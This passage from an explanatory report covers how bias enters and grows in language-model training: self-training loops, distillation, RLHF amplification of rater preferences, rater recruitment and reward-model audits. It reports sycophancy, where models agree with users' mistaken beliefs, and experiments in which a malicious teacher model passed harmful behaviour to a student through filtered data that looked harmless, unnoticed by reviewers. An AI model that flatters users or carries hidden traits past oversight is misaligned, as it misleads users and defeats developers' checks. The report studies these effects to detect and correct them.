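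Taori and Hashimoto also tested text from GPT-2, a small language model released in 2019. With sampling, about 14.5 per cent of its sentence completions were toxic both at the start and after repeated training. With a method that searches for the most probable text, the figure fell to 11.5 per cent. The original data was 23 per cent toxic, so the completions were less toxic than the data from the start, and feedback with the search method widened the gap. Feedback can therefore also increase a difference that people would welcome.

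Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification*, later tracked political slant in news articles written by GPT-2. They fine-tuned the model on 1,518 American articles, split equally between left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. They then had it write the same number of new articles, trained the next version on those, and repeated this for ten generations.

An automatic classifier judged 46.8 per cent of the original GPT-2's articles to be right-leaning. Fine-tuning on the balanced articles raised that share to 53.7 per cent. It reached 67.6 per cent by the sixth generation and then levelled off. The centrist share stayed near 35 per cent, so left-leaning articles almost disappeared.

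Human-written data dilutes a model's bias only if it does not have the same bias. Keeping a random tenth of the real articles in every round reduced the right-leaning share to about 42 per cent in the tenth generation. But when the researchers started again with only centrist articles and used the same remedy, the centrist share still grew from 72.9 to 88.2 per cent.

The results of both studies may not apply to current models, which are far larger and train on much more varied data. Wang and colleagues also generated text deterministically rather than with random sampling, which Taori and Hashimoto found to be more stable. By the tenth generation, the articles were largely incoherent, so the classifier's later classifications are less reliable. But the risk remains whenever a developer trains on outputs that are more uniform than the data behind them.

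### When people select the outputs

Developers often have people pick the best outputs, then train the model only on those. This can keep quality up. Wang and colleagues cite work in which image generators lost quality and diversity as they trained on their own pictures, and selecting good pictures helped maintain quality. But selection can narrow the data, even if the model adds no bias.

Suppose that 20 per cent of a model's answers are in a minority dialect and that each new model exactly reproduces the proportions in its training data. Without selection, the share would stay at 20 per cent. Now suppose that reviewers keep 60 per cent of the answers in standard English but only 50 per cent of equally good ones in the dialect, and the next model trains only on what they keep. After n rounds, the ratio of dialect to standard answers is

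(0.20 ÷ 0.80) × (0.50 ÷ 0.60)ⁿ

The dialect's share falls to 17 per cent after one round, 9 per cent after five and 4 per cent after ten. In this example, human review is the only source of the amplification.

Each decision may look reasonable, since reviewers reject plenty of standard answers too. To find the problem, the developer has to save the rejected answers and compare acceptance rates, because someone who inspects only the final dataset will see good answers and can't tell what is missing. About 385 answers of each kind are enough to reliably detect a difference between 60 and 50 per cent, by the calculation used earlier for comparing checkpoints.

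### Preferences hidden in unrelated answers

Sometimes the bias is not visible in the data. Developers commonly train a smaller "student" model on the answers of a larger "teacher" model, a process called distillation. Liu and colleagues tested whether the teacher's opinions would pass to the student if none of the questions asked for an opinion.

The researchers trained pairs of Llama 3.1 8B models to lean in opposite directions on politics, education or religion. Each of these teacher models answered 5,000 questions from each of three datasets, one of common-sense sentence puzzles, one of exam questions and one of school maths problems. The researchers then trained smaller Llama, Qwen and OLMo models on the answers from one dataset at a time and gave them the opinion survey.

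To measure the transfer, they subtracted one student's agreement score from the other's. For example, if the student of a teacher that favoured group 1 agreed with group 1 on 55 per cent of the questions, and the student of the opposite teacher did so on 48 per cent, the gap would be 0.07. The gap was positive for every dataset, topic, student model and teacher training method. It was largest for teachers trained with SFT and then GRPO, and smallest for those trained with SFT and then DPO.

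The exam questions cover subjects such as moral disputes and foreign policy, where a teacher's leaning might have affected some of its answers. A maths solution seems much less likely to reveal a view on religion.

*Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes another form of transfer, called subliminal learning. The researchers told a model that it loved owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything other than numbers and punctuation, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 10,000 of the remaining examples. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12 per cent of the time before training and more than 60 per cent of the time afterwards.

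Harmful behaviour spread in the same way. The researchers trained a teacher model on insecure code, which also made it give malicious answers on other subjects. They then had it solve school maths problems and removed the wrong solutions, along with any that another model flagged as suspicious. A student model trained on the remaining solutions still gave harmful answers to about 8 per cent of neutral questions, compared with less than 1 per cent for students of harmless teachers.

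Cloud and colleagues looked for the hidden traits by reading the most frequent outputs and asking a language model to find references to the traits. They also put the examples in a model's prompt to see whether it would pick up the preference without training. None of these methods reliably detected the traits.

A mathematical result suggests why. Suppose that teacher and student start with identical parameters and the teacher takes one small training step, for instance towards preferring owls. If the student then takes a small step towards imitating the teacher, on any data whatsoever,

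(change in student) · (change in teacher) ≥ 0

The dot means multiplying the two lists of parameter changes item by item and adding the products. A positive total means the student has moved partly in the teacher's direction, even if the data has nothing to do with owls. The proof covers a single small step, so it does not show how strong the effect is after a full training run.

Later experiments suggest that the effect is fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied LoRA, a fine-tuning method that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on. In the open models they tested, animal preferences passed to the student only when the add-on was neither too small nor too large, and never when they fine-tuned all the parameters. The prompt also mattered. Wolves appeared in 50 per cent of one student's answers when the prompt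 began with the same standard instructions as in training, but in only 13 per cent without them, compared with 9 per cent before training.

This makes subliminal learning a smaller worry for developers who fine-tune whole models. The question is still open, because Cloud and colleagues got their main results through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI has not published how the service works.

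The findings also conflict on which models are at risk. In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, preferences passed reliably only between models with the same or closely matched starting points, while Liu and colleagues found transfer from Llama to Qwen and OLMo. Cloud and colleagues argue that any model should be able to read a signal that has a real meaning. If they are right, the answers in Liu and colleagues' experiment may have contained meaningful traces of the teacher's opinions, which a better search might find. Repeating that experiment with Nief and colleagues' variations in prompt and fine-tuning method would help show whether the two effects are the same.

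### What to check besides the text

Reading model-written data is still worthwhile, because stereotypes, false claims and one-sided arguments are often obvious. But a reviewer who finds nothing wrong cannot conclude that the data is neutral, so the review has to include the teacher. The developer should run the paired-prompt tests on the teacher before it writes any data, and record which model and instructions produced each example. If a bias turns up later, the developer can use these records to remove everything the biased teacher wrote.

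A small trial run can reveal biases that reviewers cannot find by reading the data. The developer has two different teachers answer the same questions, trains a copy of a small model on each set of answers, and compares the copies on bias tests. If the copies differ by more than repeated runs with the same teacher do, the choice of teacher affects the model's bias. The developer should repeat the tests on the full-sized model, with and without the standard instructions used in training. Otherwise, a preference like the one for wolves could go unnoticed until users encounter it.

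## How preference training enlarges a small rater bias

Preference training can turn a small bias among raters into a large one in the model. If raters choose the biased answer in 55 per cent of comparisons, the trained model may give biased answers 88 per cent of the time.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the mathematics for sycophancy, where the biased answer agrees with a user's mistaken belief. Their first theorem holds for any measurable behaviour in an answer, so it also covers stereotyping, such as always making the doctor in a story a man.

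### From raters' choices to rewards

In RLHF, developers usually fit the reward model to the raters' choices with the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If answers A and B have rewards r_A and r_B, then

probability that a rater picks A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Equal rewards give 50 per cent, and the larger A's advantage, the closer the probability gets to 100. Turned round, with P as the probability that raters pick A, the formula gives the reward gap:

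r_A − r_B = ln(P ÷ (1 − P))

If raters pick the biased answer 55 per cent of the time, the gap is ln(0.55 ÷ 0.45), or about 0.20.

Only pairs with one biased and one unbiased answer can create this gap. That fits Bhatia and colleagues' finding that preference training hardly changed a model's opinions when both answers in a pair expressed the same opinion.

A 55 per cent lean is hard to spot in the labels. Unbiased raters labelling 100 mixed pairs would have an almost one in five chance of picking the biased answer at least 55 times. At the error rates used earlier for comparing checkpoints, a developer needs about 780 mixed pairs to detect the lean reliably.

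### From rewards to a different mix of answers

The developers then train the language model to maximise

average reward − (1 ÷ β) × KL

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new model has moved. It is the average, over the new model's answers, of ln(new probability ÷ old probability), and it is zero if nothing has changed. β is the optimization strength. A high β makes moving away cheap, so the model changes more for the same reward. (Many papers use β for the penalty instead, which is 1 divided by the strength.)

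At the best possible trade-off, shifting a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing. This requires reward − (1 ÷ β) × ln(new probability ÷ old probability) to be the same for every answer, which gives

new probability = old probability × e^(β × reward) ÷ Z

Training thus multiplies each answer's old probability by a weight that grows exponentially with its reward. Dividing by Z, the average weight, makes the new probabilities add up to 1. DPO is designed to produce the same result.

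### A worked example

Suppose a model gives only two kinds of answer, biased and unbiased, and all answers of one kind have the same reward. The formula then reduces to

new odds of a biased answer = old odds × (P ÷ (1 − P))^β

The table shows the share of biased answers after training when raters pick the biased answer 55 per cent of the time.

| Optimization strength | Starting from 50% biased | Starting from 20% biased | Starting from 1% biased |
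|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 23% | 1.2% |
| 5 | 73% | 41% | 3% |
| 10 | 88% | 65% | 7% |
| 50 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99.6% |

A model that starts evenly split matches the raters' 55 per cent at strength 1 and exceeds it at any higher strength. If raters are split 50–50, the model's odds are multiplied by 1, so they stay the same at any strength.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) derived the same two-answer formula in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*. They report that developers typically use penalties of 0.01 to 0.1, which correspond to strengths of 10 to 100. At strength 10, an answer that 80 per cent of people prefer would appear 99.9999 per cent of the time.

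*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) points out that, without a penalty for moving away from the original model, preference training teaches a language model to always give the response most raters prefer, even if the majority is only 51 per cent. The paper also shows that a perfect reward model would not solve the problem, because training would still favour the response with the higher reward even if the reward model represented the 51–49 split accurately.

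The same amplification helps when the majority is right. If raters pick the correct answer only 55 per cent of the time because they are careless, training at strength 10 makes an evenly split model correct 88 per cent of the time. Slocum and colleagues suggest that some exaggeration of the majority view can help for this reason. But training amplifies a shared prejudice in the same way as a shared ability to recognise good answers.

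### When a behaviour grows

In practice, biased answers differ from one another in quality, and so do unbiased ones. The first theorem of Shapira and colleagues covers this general case. Let g measure the behaviour in an answer, for example 1 if it is biased and 0 if not. Then

change in average g = Cov(g, e^(β × reward)) ÷ Z

Cov is the covariance over the starting model's answers. It is positive if biased answers tend to have larger weights than unbiased ones. A behaviour therefore becomes more common exactly when it is positively correlated with the weight, and less common when the correlation is negative.

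For a behaviour that is either present or absent, this becomes

change = p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) ÷ Z

where p is the starting share of biased answers, and m₁ and m₀ are the average weights of biased and unbiased answers. In the example with p = 0.5 and strength 5, m₁ is 2.73, m₀ is 1 and Z is 1.86. The change is 0.25 × 1.73 ÷ 1.86 = 0.23, which takes the share from 50 to 73 per cent as before.

At low strengths, the change is roughly β × Cov(g, reward), so its direction depends only on which kind of answer has the higher average reward. Shapira and colleagues show that, if the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters' choices, a developer can find the sign of this difference from the labels by averaging ln(P ÷ (1 − P)) over mixed pairs.

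Raters can favour sycophantic answers on average without favouring either side of a debate. They may prefer an answer that supports gun control when the user does, and one that opposes it when the user doesn't. A dataset with equal numbers of users on each side can therefore still teach the model to agree with whoever is asking.

### When the calculation misleads

A few answers that raters like very much can reverse the direction of change. Suppose every biased answer has a reward of 0.2, while 95 per cent of unbiased answers have a reward of 0 and the other 5 per cent are excellent, with a reward of 1. Raters still pick the biased answer in about 54 per cent of mixed pairs. Starting from an even split, training at strength 1 raises the biased share to 53 per cent, but training at strength 5 lowers it to 25 per cent, because the exponential gives the few excellent answers much more weight.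 Similarly, if a few biased answers are exceptionally popular, strong training can raise the biased share even when raters usually prefer unbiased answers. A developer who knows only how often biased answers win therefore can't be sure whether strong training will increase or reduce the bias.

The formula also assumes an unlimited supply of comparisons, a reward model that can fit any pattern and training that reaches the exact optimum. Real developers have limited data and often stop training early. Errors in the reward model can also mask a small bias. Shapira and colleagues give a condition under which the learned rewards are certain to favour the biased answers despite such errors. Under it, if all the win rates lie between 10 and 90 per cent, a lean of 0.20 is certain to carry over only when the reward model's predictions are off by less than about 1.8 percentage points on average. With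 larger errors, the bias might still carry over.

A starting model that almost always gives the same kind of answer changes little, because p × (1 − p) is close to zero. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model is largely protected if it gives the correct answer high probability whatever the user believes. The last row of the table shows that this protection fails in theory if the strength is high enough. In practice it may last longer, because an answer with a probability of 1 in 10,000 will rarely appear during training to be rewarded.

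### Do raters and reward models lean this way?

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), the usual source for the claim that raters reward agreement, reports that in a public set of comparisons from Anthropic, any single feature of an answer changed its chance of being preferred by up to about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. A six-point effect would raise an even chance to 56 per cent, close to the 55 per cent in the worked example, though raters in the same data also favoured truthful answers.

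Later results are more mixed. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an automatic grader to compare preferred and rejected answers in three datasets. In the Anthropic data, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one in 35.5 per cent of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9 per cent, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries.

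Much of this agreement was appropriate, because the user was right. For mistaken claims about moral or interpersonal matters, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in the Anthropic data and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where people slightly preferred to see the user challenged. In 1,404 requests for personal advice, *ELEPHANT* (2025) found more emotional validation in the preferred answers, but no difference in how readily they accepted the user's framing of the problem. Because the preference for agreement varies with the dataset and the kind of agreement, a developer has to measure it in its own data.

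To test whether reward models had learned such leanings, Shapira and colleagues examined three public ones trained on human comparisons. They added a mistaken belief to factual questions, such as "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure" after a question about whether muscle can turn into fat. Other prompts challenged a previous answer. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when instructed to agree with the user and 64 when instructed to be accurate.

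The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on 30 to 40 per cent of prompts, so on most prompts the reward was higher for correcting the user. Some of the difference may come from style, because the instructions to agree could have produced warmer or more confident prose, and the researchers did not control for length or sentiment.

Reward models can also favour stereotypes. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, found that 12 of 16 reward models significantly favoured gender stereotypes and 12 favoured occupational ones, while none significantly favoured the opposite. For race, seven favoured the stereotype and seven favoured the opposite. They did not train language models on these rewards, so the effect on finished assistants is unknown.

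### Testing the prediction

Shapira and colleagues checked whether the measured lean predicts how behaviour changes. They used best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers to a prompt and a reward model picks the one with the highest reward. This involves no further training, but it also favours high-reward answers, and a larger N has a similar effect to a higher β. The corresponding theorem is

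change in average g = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

where U is the share of the starting model's answers whose reward is no higher than this one's. Raising U to a high power leaves substantial weight only on answers near the top of the ranking.

Best-of-N selection depends on the order of the rewards, not their size. In the simplified example, where every biased answer has a slightly higher reward than every unbiased one, the selected answer is biased unless all N candidates are unbiased. If 20 per cent of the model's answers are biased, the share among selected answers is 59 per cent with N = 4 and 97 per cent with N = 16, however small the difference in reward. In practice, the rewards of biased and unbiased answers overlap, which weakens the effect.

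As predicted, the selected answers became more sycophantic as N grew on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less sycophantic on the others. The researchers had measured the reward model's lean on answers from a different language model, so the lean carried over from one model to another. But they used the same reward model to measure the lean and to select the answers, which makes this a fairly easy test. They also found that a model trained with PPO was more sycophantic than the SFT model it started from. This comparison covers only one pair of checkpoints, but it fits OpenAI's explanation for its sycophantic GPT-4o update of 2025.

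Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, test training more directly by planting the bias themselves. They signed pairs of answers with first names associated with women or men and with Black or white people. Sixty simulated raters, most with a built-in preference for women's names and for Black names, then voted on the answers. Before training, the models signed with each group's names about equally often.

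After DPO, two models of different sizes signed with a woman's name 96 to 97 per cent of the time and with a Black name 99 per cent of the time. For race, one group of simulated raters had the opposite preference, so the Black name received just 67 per cent of the votes in pairs that differed only in the name. The formula predicts this increase from 67 to 99 per cent at a strength of about 6.6. Because the raters were simulated, the experiment tests the mechanism but does not measure human prejudice.

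The results were less regular with real raters. In a dataset with 227 annotators, longer answers and answers with Markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, each won about 73 per cent of the time. DPO made the smaller model's answers 96 tokens longer on average, but it raised the share with formatting by only 3.5 percentage points, which could be chance. Equally strong preferences in the labels can have very different effects, so developers have to test the trained model as well as measure the preferences in the labels.

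Real training can also have a much smaller effect than the formula suggests. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with an AI judge in place of raters. They compared instructions that emphasised values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, such as empathy and social harmony, with instructions that played those values down. After 1,000 training steps, the instructions that emphasised these values had produced only 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement.

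### Bias from the raters' working conditions

Bias may also come from the state raters are in while they work. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that people under sustained stress, such as from reading about abuse or suicide, may come to prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional validation.

A hypothetical example shows how strain on raters could affect the reward. If raters make 20 per cent of the comparisons under strain, and strain raises the chance of choosing the validating answer by 15 points, that answer's overall win rate rises by 0.20 × 0.15, or 3 points. A rise from 50 to 53 per cent creates a reward gap of about 0.12. By the formula for two kinds of answer, a model that starts evenly split would give the validating answer 65 per cent of the time at strength 5 and 77 per cent at strength 10.

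Hiring more raters under the same conditions would not remove a shared bias, because errors in the same direction don't average out. Checks on whether raters agree could miss it too. Shared conditions also make the data less informative than it looks. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

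Nobody has shown that this effect exists or measured its size in a real system. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderators, who do related work, rather than from people comparing chatbot answers. A developer could test for the effect quite easily by giving raters some of the same pairs of answers early and late in their shifts, or before and after a run of distressing prompts, and checking whether their choices shift in a consistent direction.

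### Penalising the behaviour

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief:

corrected reward = reward − λ × A

A is 1 if the answer agrees and 0 if it doesn't. The smallest penalty that stops agreement from increasing is

λ = (1 ÷ β) × ln(m₁ ÷ m₀)

or zero if m₁ is no larger than m₀. In the worked example λ is 0.20, exactly the reward gap the raters created, and the share of biased answers stays at its starting level. The researchers prove that, of all the ways to prevent an increase, this one stays closest to the model that ordinary RLHF would have produced. Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would be impractical, so they also derive a single penalty that prevents an increase on average.

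They did not test the correction in training, but they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection. Even if the correction works perfectly, it only stops the bias from growing, so a model that gives biased answers half the time before training will still do so afterwards.

The correction also needs a detector that reliably recognises the behaviour. Users often imply a belief without stating it, and a neutral answer can be hard to tell from mild agreement. Training will also make the biased answers that the detector misses more common. Suppose half of a model's answers are biased and the detector misses a fifth of those, or 10 per cent of all answers. With the penalty of 0.20 and training at strength 10, these missed answers would grow to 45 per cent of the total, and the overall share of biased answers would rise to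 70 per cent. People therefore have to keep checking the detector against fresh answers during training, because a sample from the starting model would contain few of the cases that later become common.

Slocum and colleagues instead change the training objective so that developers can control the variety of answers separately from how closely the model stays to its starting point. At one setting, a model that starts evenly split would reproduce the raters' 55 per cent. But the raters' own bias would remain, and quality began to suffer at such settings.

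Ferrara and colleagues correct for the bias in the labels. Their version of DPO estimates how much raters favour a named attribute, such as a woman's signature, and learns less from comparisons in which the favoured attribute won. This removed 81 to 95 per cent of the shift that ordinary DPO had caused in the signature experiment. But the developer has to name the attribute in advance, and a program has to be able to detect it in each answer. When the researchers named only one of the two biased attributes, the model still favoured the other.

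They also prove that votes alone cannot show whether a preference shared by every rater is a bias. If all raters favour answers signed by women to the same degree, the votes are the same as they would be if those answers were better. So someone has to decide that a signature should not count before any of these corrections can remove its influence.

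## Choosing raters and auditing the reward model

A developer who collects human preferences has to choose raters carefully, because their votes cannot reveal a bias they all share. The developer then decides what to tell the raters, how many should judge each pair of answers, and what to do when they disagree. With RLHF, the developer may also catch a bias by testing the reward model before training the language model against it.

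### Whom to recruit

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI chose raters for InstructGPT, an early RLHF model. The company hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, looking for people who were sensitive to the preferences of different groups and good at spotting harmful answers. It gave candidates a screening test and checked how often they agreed with its researchers. Most of those hired were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. Selecting for agreement makes labels more consistent, but it can also exclude the people most likely to notice a bias that the researchers share.

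OpenAI split the contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the held-out group's choices with 69.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 72.4 per cent for the groups they were trained on. They had therefore learned more than the quirks of a few individuals. But all the contractors had passed the same screening, so the result is weak evidence about how well the models would predict the wider public's choices.

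Outsiders often know little about the raters behind more recent systems. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found only limited documentation of who had labelled most of the datasets used to train reward models. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, the RLHF datasets available for analysis in 2026 often include timestamps but do not reliably identify raters, and usually omit their workload and breaks. Some research datasets, however, record raters' age, gender or nationality. The developers of Olmo 3 Think also disclosed that no person had chosen its preferred answers.

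Labels can depend on who the raters are. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite 2022 work by Maarten Sap and colleagues showing that people's beliefs and identities influence what they label as toxic. *Label from Somewhere* (2026) lists similar findings for judgments of political stance and sentiment.

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, tested whether such differences change which language model people prefer. They had 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, talk to 21 models and rate the answers. Llama 7B ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than overall, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. Some of this may be chance, since rankings from random samples of 100 people also varied considerably.

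In a simulation, Kirk and colleagues let small panels drawn from the US participants choose one model for everybody. Smaller panels were more likely to choose a model that the population rated poorly, and all-male panels tended to choose models that were worse for everyone else. Panels of 100 white participants served the population as a whole better than representative panels of the same size but left non-white participants worse off, so a developer who looked only at average satisfaction would have picked the all-white panel.

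Recruiting at random can also leave a small group with few or no raters. If a group makes up 5 per cent of the population, a random team of 40 will include two of its members on average, and has a 13 per cent chance of including none. A developer who needs a particular group's judgment has to recruit enough of its members deliberately.

### What to tell the raters

The instructions raters need depend on what the developer wants from them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes raters who extend the designers' judgment to new cases from raters who provide evidence. Raters who extend the designers' judgment need detailed rules, and the designers can overrule any label they disagree with. If raters provide evidence about what a community believes, their disagreement with the designers is a reason to reconsider the model's behaviour.

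Developers learn less about raters' own judgments when they also ask them to apply a set standard. If a developer recruited speakers of a dialect to find out which answers they consider demeaning, then gave them a list of what counts as demeaning, their labels would mostly repeat the list.

Instructions can also introduce a bias that no rater had. OpenAI told its contractors to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and its researchers suspected this was why InstructGPT hedged too much, even on simple questions. The researchers also prioritised helpfulness over harmlessness when collecting training labels, which could lead a rater to choose the more useful of two answers even if it contained a stereotype. Testing the instructions on a few hundred pairs before the main collection, and comparing the labels with those from raters who received no instructions, would help expose such effects.

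### How many raters per pair

To save money, OpenAI had most comparisons judged by only one contractor each. When several contractors judged the same comparison, any two of them agreed about 73 per cent of the time.

An agreement rate like this can have very different causes. Suppose that every rater is a little careless and picks the less popular answer in a random 16 per cent of pairs. Two raters will then agree with probability

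0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73

Suppose instead that nobody is careless, but 16 per cent of raters belong to a group that consistently prefers the other answer. Two randomly chosen raters will still agree 73 per cent of the time, but the disagreement is now a minority's considered view rather than noise.

The developer can tell the cases apart from each rater's record. If everyone judges the same 50 pairs, careless raters will each choose the less popular answer about eight times. In the other case, most raters will never choose it and a few will choose it every time. This check requires several raters per pair and a way to link each rater's choices across pairs. A random subset of the pairs is enough, so the extra cost can be modest. Ferrara and colleagues recommend treating rater identifiers, and any estimate of an individual's bias, as personal data.

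### Combining judgments that differ

Majority voting can erase the preferences of a consistent minority, and adding raters to each pair makes this worse. In an invented example, one answer in each pair contains a joke about an accent. Eighty per cent of raters find the joke harmless and choose the answer with it because it is livelier. The other 20 per cent have the accent, find the joke demeaning and always choose the answer without it. The table shows how often the final label favours the answer without the joke when the developer assigns raters to pairs at random.

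| Method | Labels favouring the answer without the joke |
|---|---|
| One rater per pair | 20% |
| Three raters, every vote kept | 20% |
| Three raters, majority vote | 10% |
| Five raters, majority vote | 6% |
| Three raters, only unanimous pairs kept | 1.5% |

Discarding the preference pairs that raters disagree on does the most damage. Those pairs may be the only ones that contain the minority's view, and the resulting dataset would appear to have perfect agreement. This kind of filtering is legitimate for some other purposes. For example, *BenchPreS* (2026), a test of when chatbots should apply users' stored preferences, kept only items on which three annotators agreed, because a benchmark needs clear right answers.

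Keeping every vote is not enough to protect the minority, because strong preference training exaggerates an 80–20 split until answers without the joke almost disappear. The developer also has to use the votes differently, for example by training a separate reward model for each group or by giving some votes more weight.

The InstructGPT researchers suggested giving more weight to a minority group's raters when a text mainly affects that group. In the example, each minority rater's vote would have to count four times to balance the majority. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also mention jury learning, which retains dissenting views instead of reducing them to one majority label. They also mention a study in which models that preserved individual annotators' views could outperform majority voting on subjective tasks.

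Weighting by group is difficult because someone must decide which group a text affects, and its members may disagree, as the native speakers of African American English did about which texts reinforced stereotypes. *Label from Somewhere* warns that fixed demographic labels can hide which part of a person's identity mattered to a judgment. It therefore makes sense to ask raters for their reasons when they disagree.

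### Letting the public set the rules

Developers can also involve the public without asking anyone to compare answers. Anthropic's Constitutional AI method trains a model to follow a list of written principles called a constitution. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) had members of the public write one.

The researchers recruited 1,002 US adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, but not by race, which the recruitment company's tools did not cover. Participants proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on each other's proposals. After the researchers removed duplicates and unsuitable statements, 275 remained. An algorithm then sorted participants into two groups with similar voting patterns and scored each statement:

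consensus = share agreeing in group A × share agreeing in group B

Statements needed a score of about 0.72 to enter the constitution. A statement with 98 per cent support in one group and 60 per cent in the other would score 0.59 and fail, while one with 86 per cent in both would score 0.74 and pass. This prevents the larger group from outvoting the smaller one. But it protects only groups that the algorithm finds, so a small minority scattered across both could still be outvoted on every statement.

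Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's own. About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped, but the public's emphasised impartiality and accessibility for disabled people more. The model trained on the public's constitution had lower bias scores in all nine categories of the BBQ benchmark, with a comparatively large improvement for disability. The two models had about the same maths and language scores.

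Both models used the same human feedback on helpfulness and the same random seeds, so the constitution is the likely cause of the difference. But one pair of models is too few to tell how much the result would vary between training runs. The public's model also declined more often to give political opinions. Because the text of these BBQ questions does not give the answer, a model that withholds judgment more readily will score as less biased, but the stories it writes might not be less stereotyped.

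PRISM's participants also wrote instructions for an ideal assistant, and *Chain of Alignment* (2024) is a later attempt to bring public input into model rules. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that people can understand and debate written principles more easily than the choices of crowdworkers. But this kind of public input changes only the rules, so any bias in the human preference labels remains. A rule may also have little effect, and *C3AI* (2025) points out that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained on a constitution follows each principle.

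### Testing with counterfactual pairs

After training a reward model, the developer can test what it rewards with counterfactual pairs, which are answers to the same question that differ, as far as possible, only in one suspect feature. If the scores differ consistently, the feature is the likely cause.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used this method to test for five features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. A language model rewrote an answer to strengthen one feature, such as by adding jargon, and then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewrites with each other rather than with the original answer, so any general polish from rewriting would affect both.

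For each feature, they used 100 questions and had three people judge every pair. They then calculated two figures:

- The skew is the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the answer with the feature a higher score.
- The miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the reward model's choice conflicts with the majority of the human judges.

The choices of four reward models conflicted with the human majority in 39.4 per cent of cases, averaged over the models and all five features. A model that chose at random would conflict in about half. Some conflict is unavoidable because a majority of three people is uncertain. All four models were trained on the same preference data, so other reward models may do better or worse.

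An audit needs both the skew and the rate of conflict with human choices, because a developer who checked only the skew would have worried about lists and overlooked sycophancy. The reward models favoured lists most of the time, but so did people, and the two conflicted in only about 15 per cent of cases. The models chose the flattering answer about as often as people did, but for different questions, so they conflicted with people in 40.6 per cent of cases.

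The results also suggest that a bias can grow before reinforcement learning begins. When only one answer in a training pair contained jargon, raters had chosen that answer 54.4 per cent of the time. On the counterfactual pairs, people slightly disliked these features overall (the average correlation between a feature and being preferred was −0.12), while the reward models clearly favoured them (+0.36).

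To correct this, the researchers trained the reward models on extra pairs in which an answer with the unwanted feature lost. Average miscalibration fell to 32.5 per cent, mostly because it improved for vagueness and jargon. But it rose from 12.6 to 17.3 per cent for lists and from 40.6 to 44.4 per cent for sycophancy, where the correction overshot. The average score on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed, so a developer who relied on it would have missed both the improvements and the damage. A developer therefore has to repeat the whole audit after any repair.

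Developers can use the same method to test for social bias by changing a name or pronoun. This test is simpler in one respect, because developers can often decide in advance that the feature should make no difference, and then they don't need human votes for comparison.

### Biases that come from the base model

A reward model can be biased even when its training labels are not, because developers usually build it by further training an existing language model, and some of that model's biases survive. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* by having reward models score one-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

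A comparison of ten leading reward models, some built on Google's Gemma and some on Meta's Llama, found that those built on Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and those built on Gemma to words about relationships, such as "friends". Even when two models came from the same developer and were trained on the same preferences, the one built on Llama scored variations of "Freedom" highest, while the one built on Gemma scored variations of "Love" highest. The underlying language models differed in the same way before any reward training.

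Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on both base models, with identical data and settings. In training on about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third and then stopped narrowing. In runs with different amounts of data, overcoming most of the difference between Llama and Gemma took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000 comparisons.

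These experiments used small models and LoRA fine-tuning, which may preserve more of the base model than full training would, and a preference for "love" over "freedom" is not a social bias. But if values can pass from a base model to a reward model, stereotypes probably can too. A developer can check by training reward models from two base models with the same labels and testing both on the same counterfactual pairs. If only one is biased, the base model is a more likely source than the raters.

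### Gender minorities

DPO has no separate reward model to audit, but its training creates an implicit reward for every answer:

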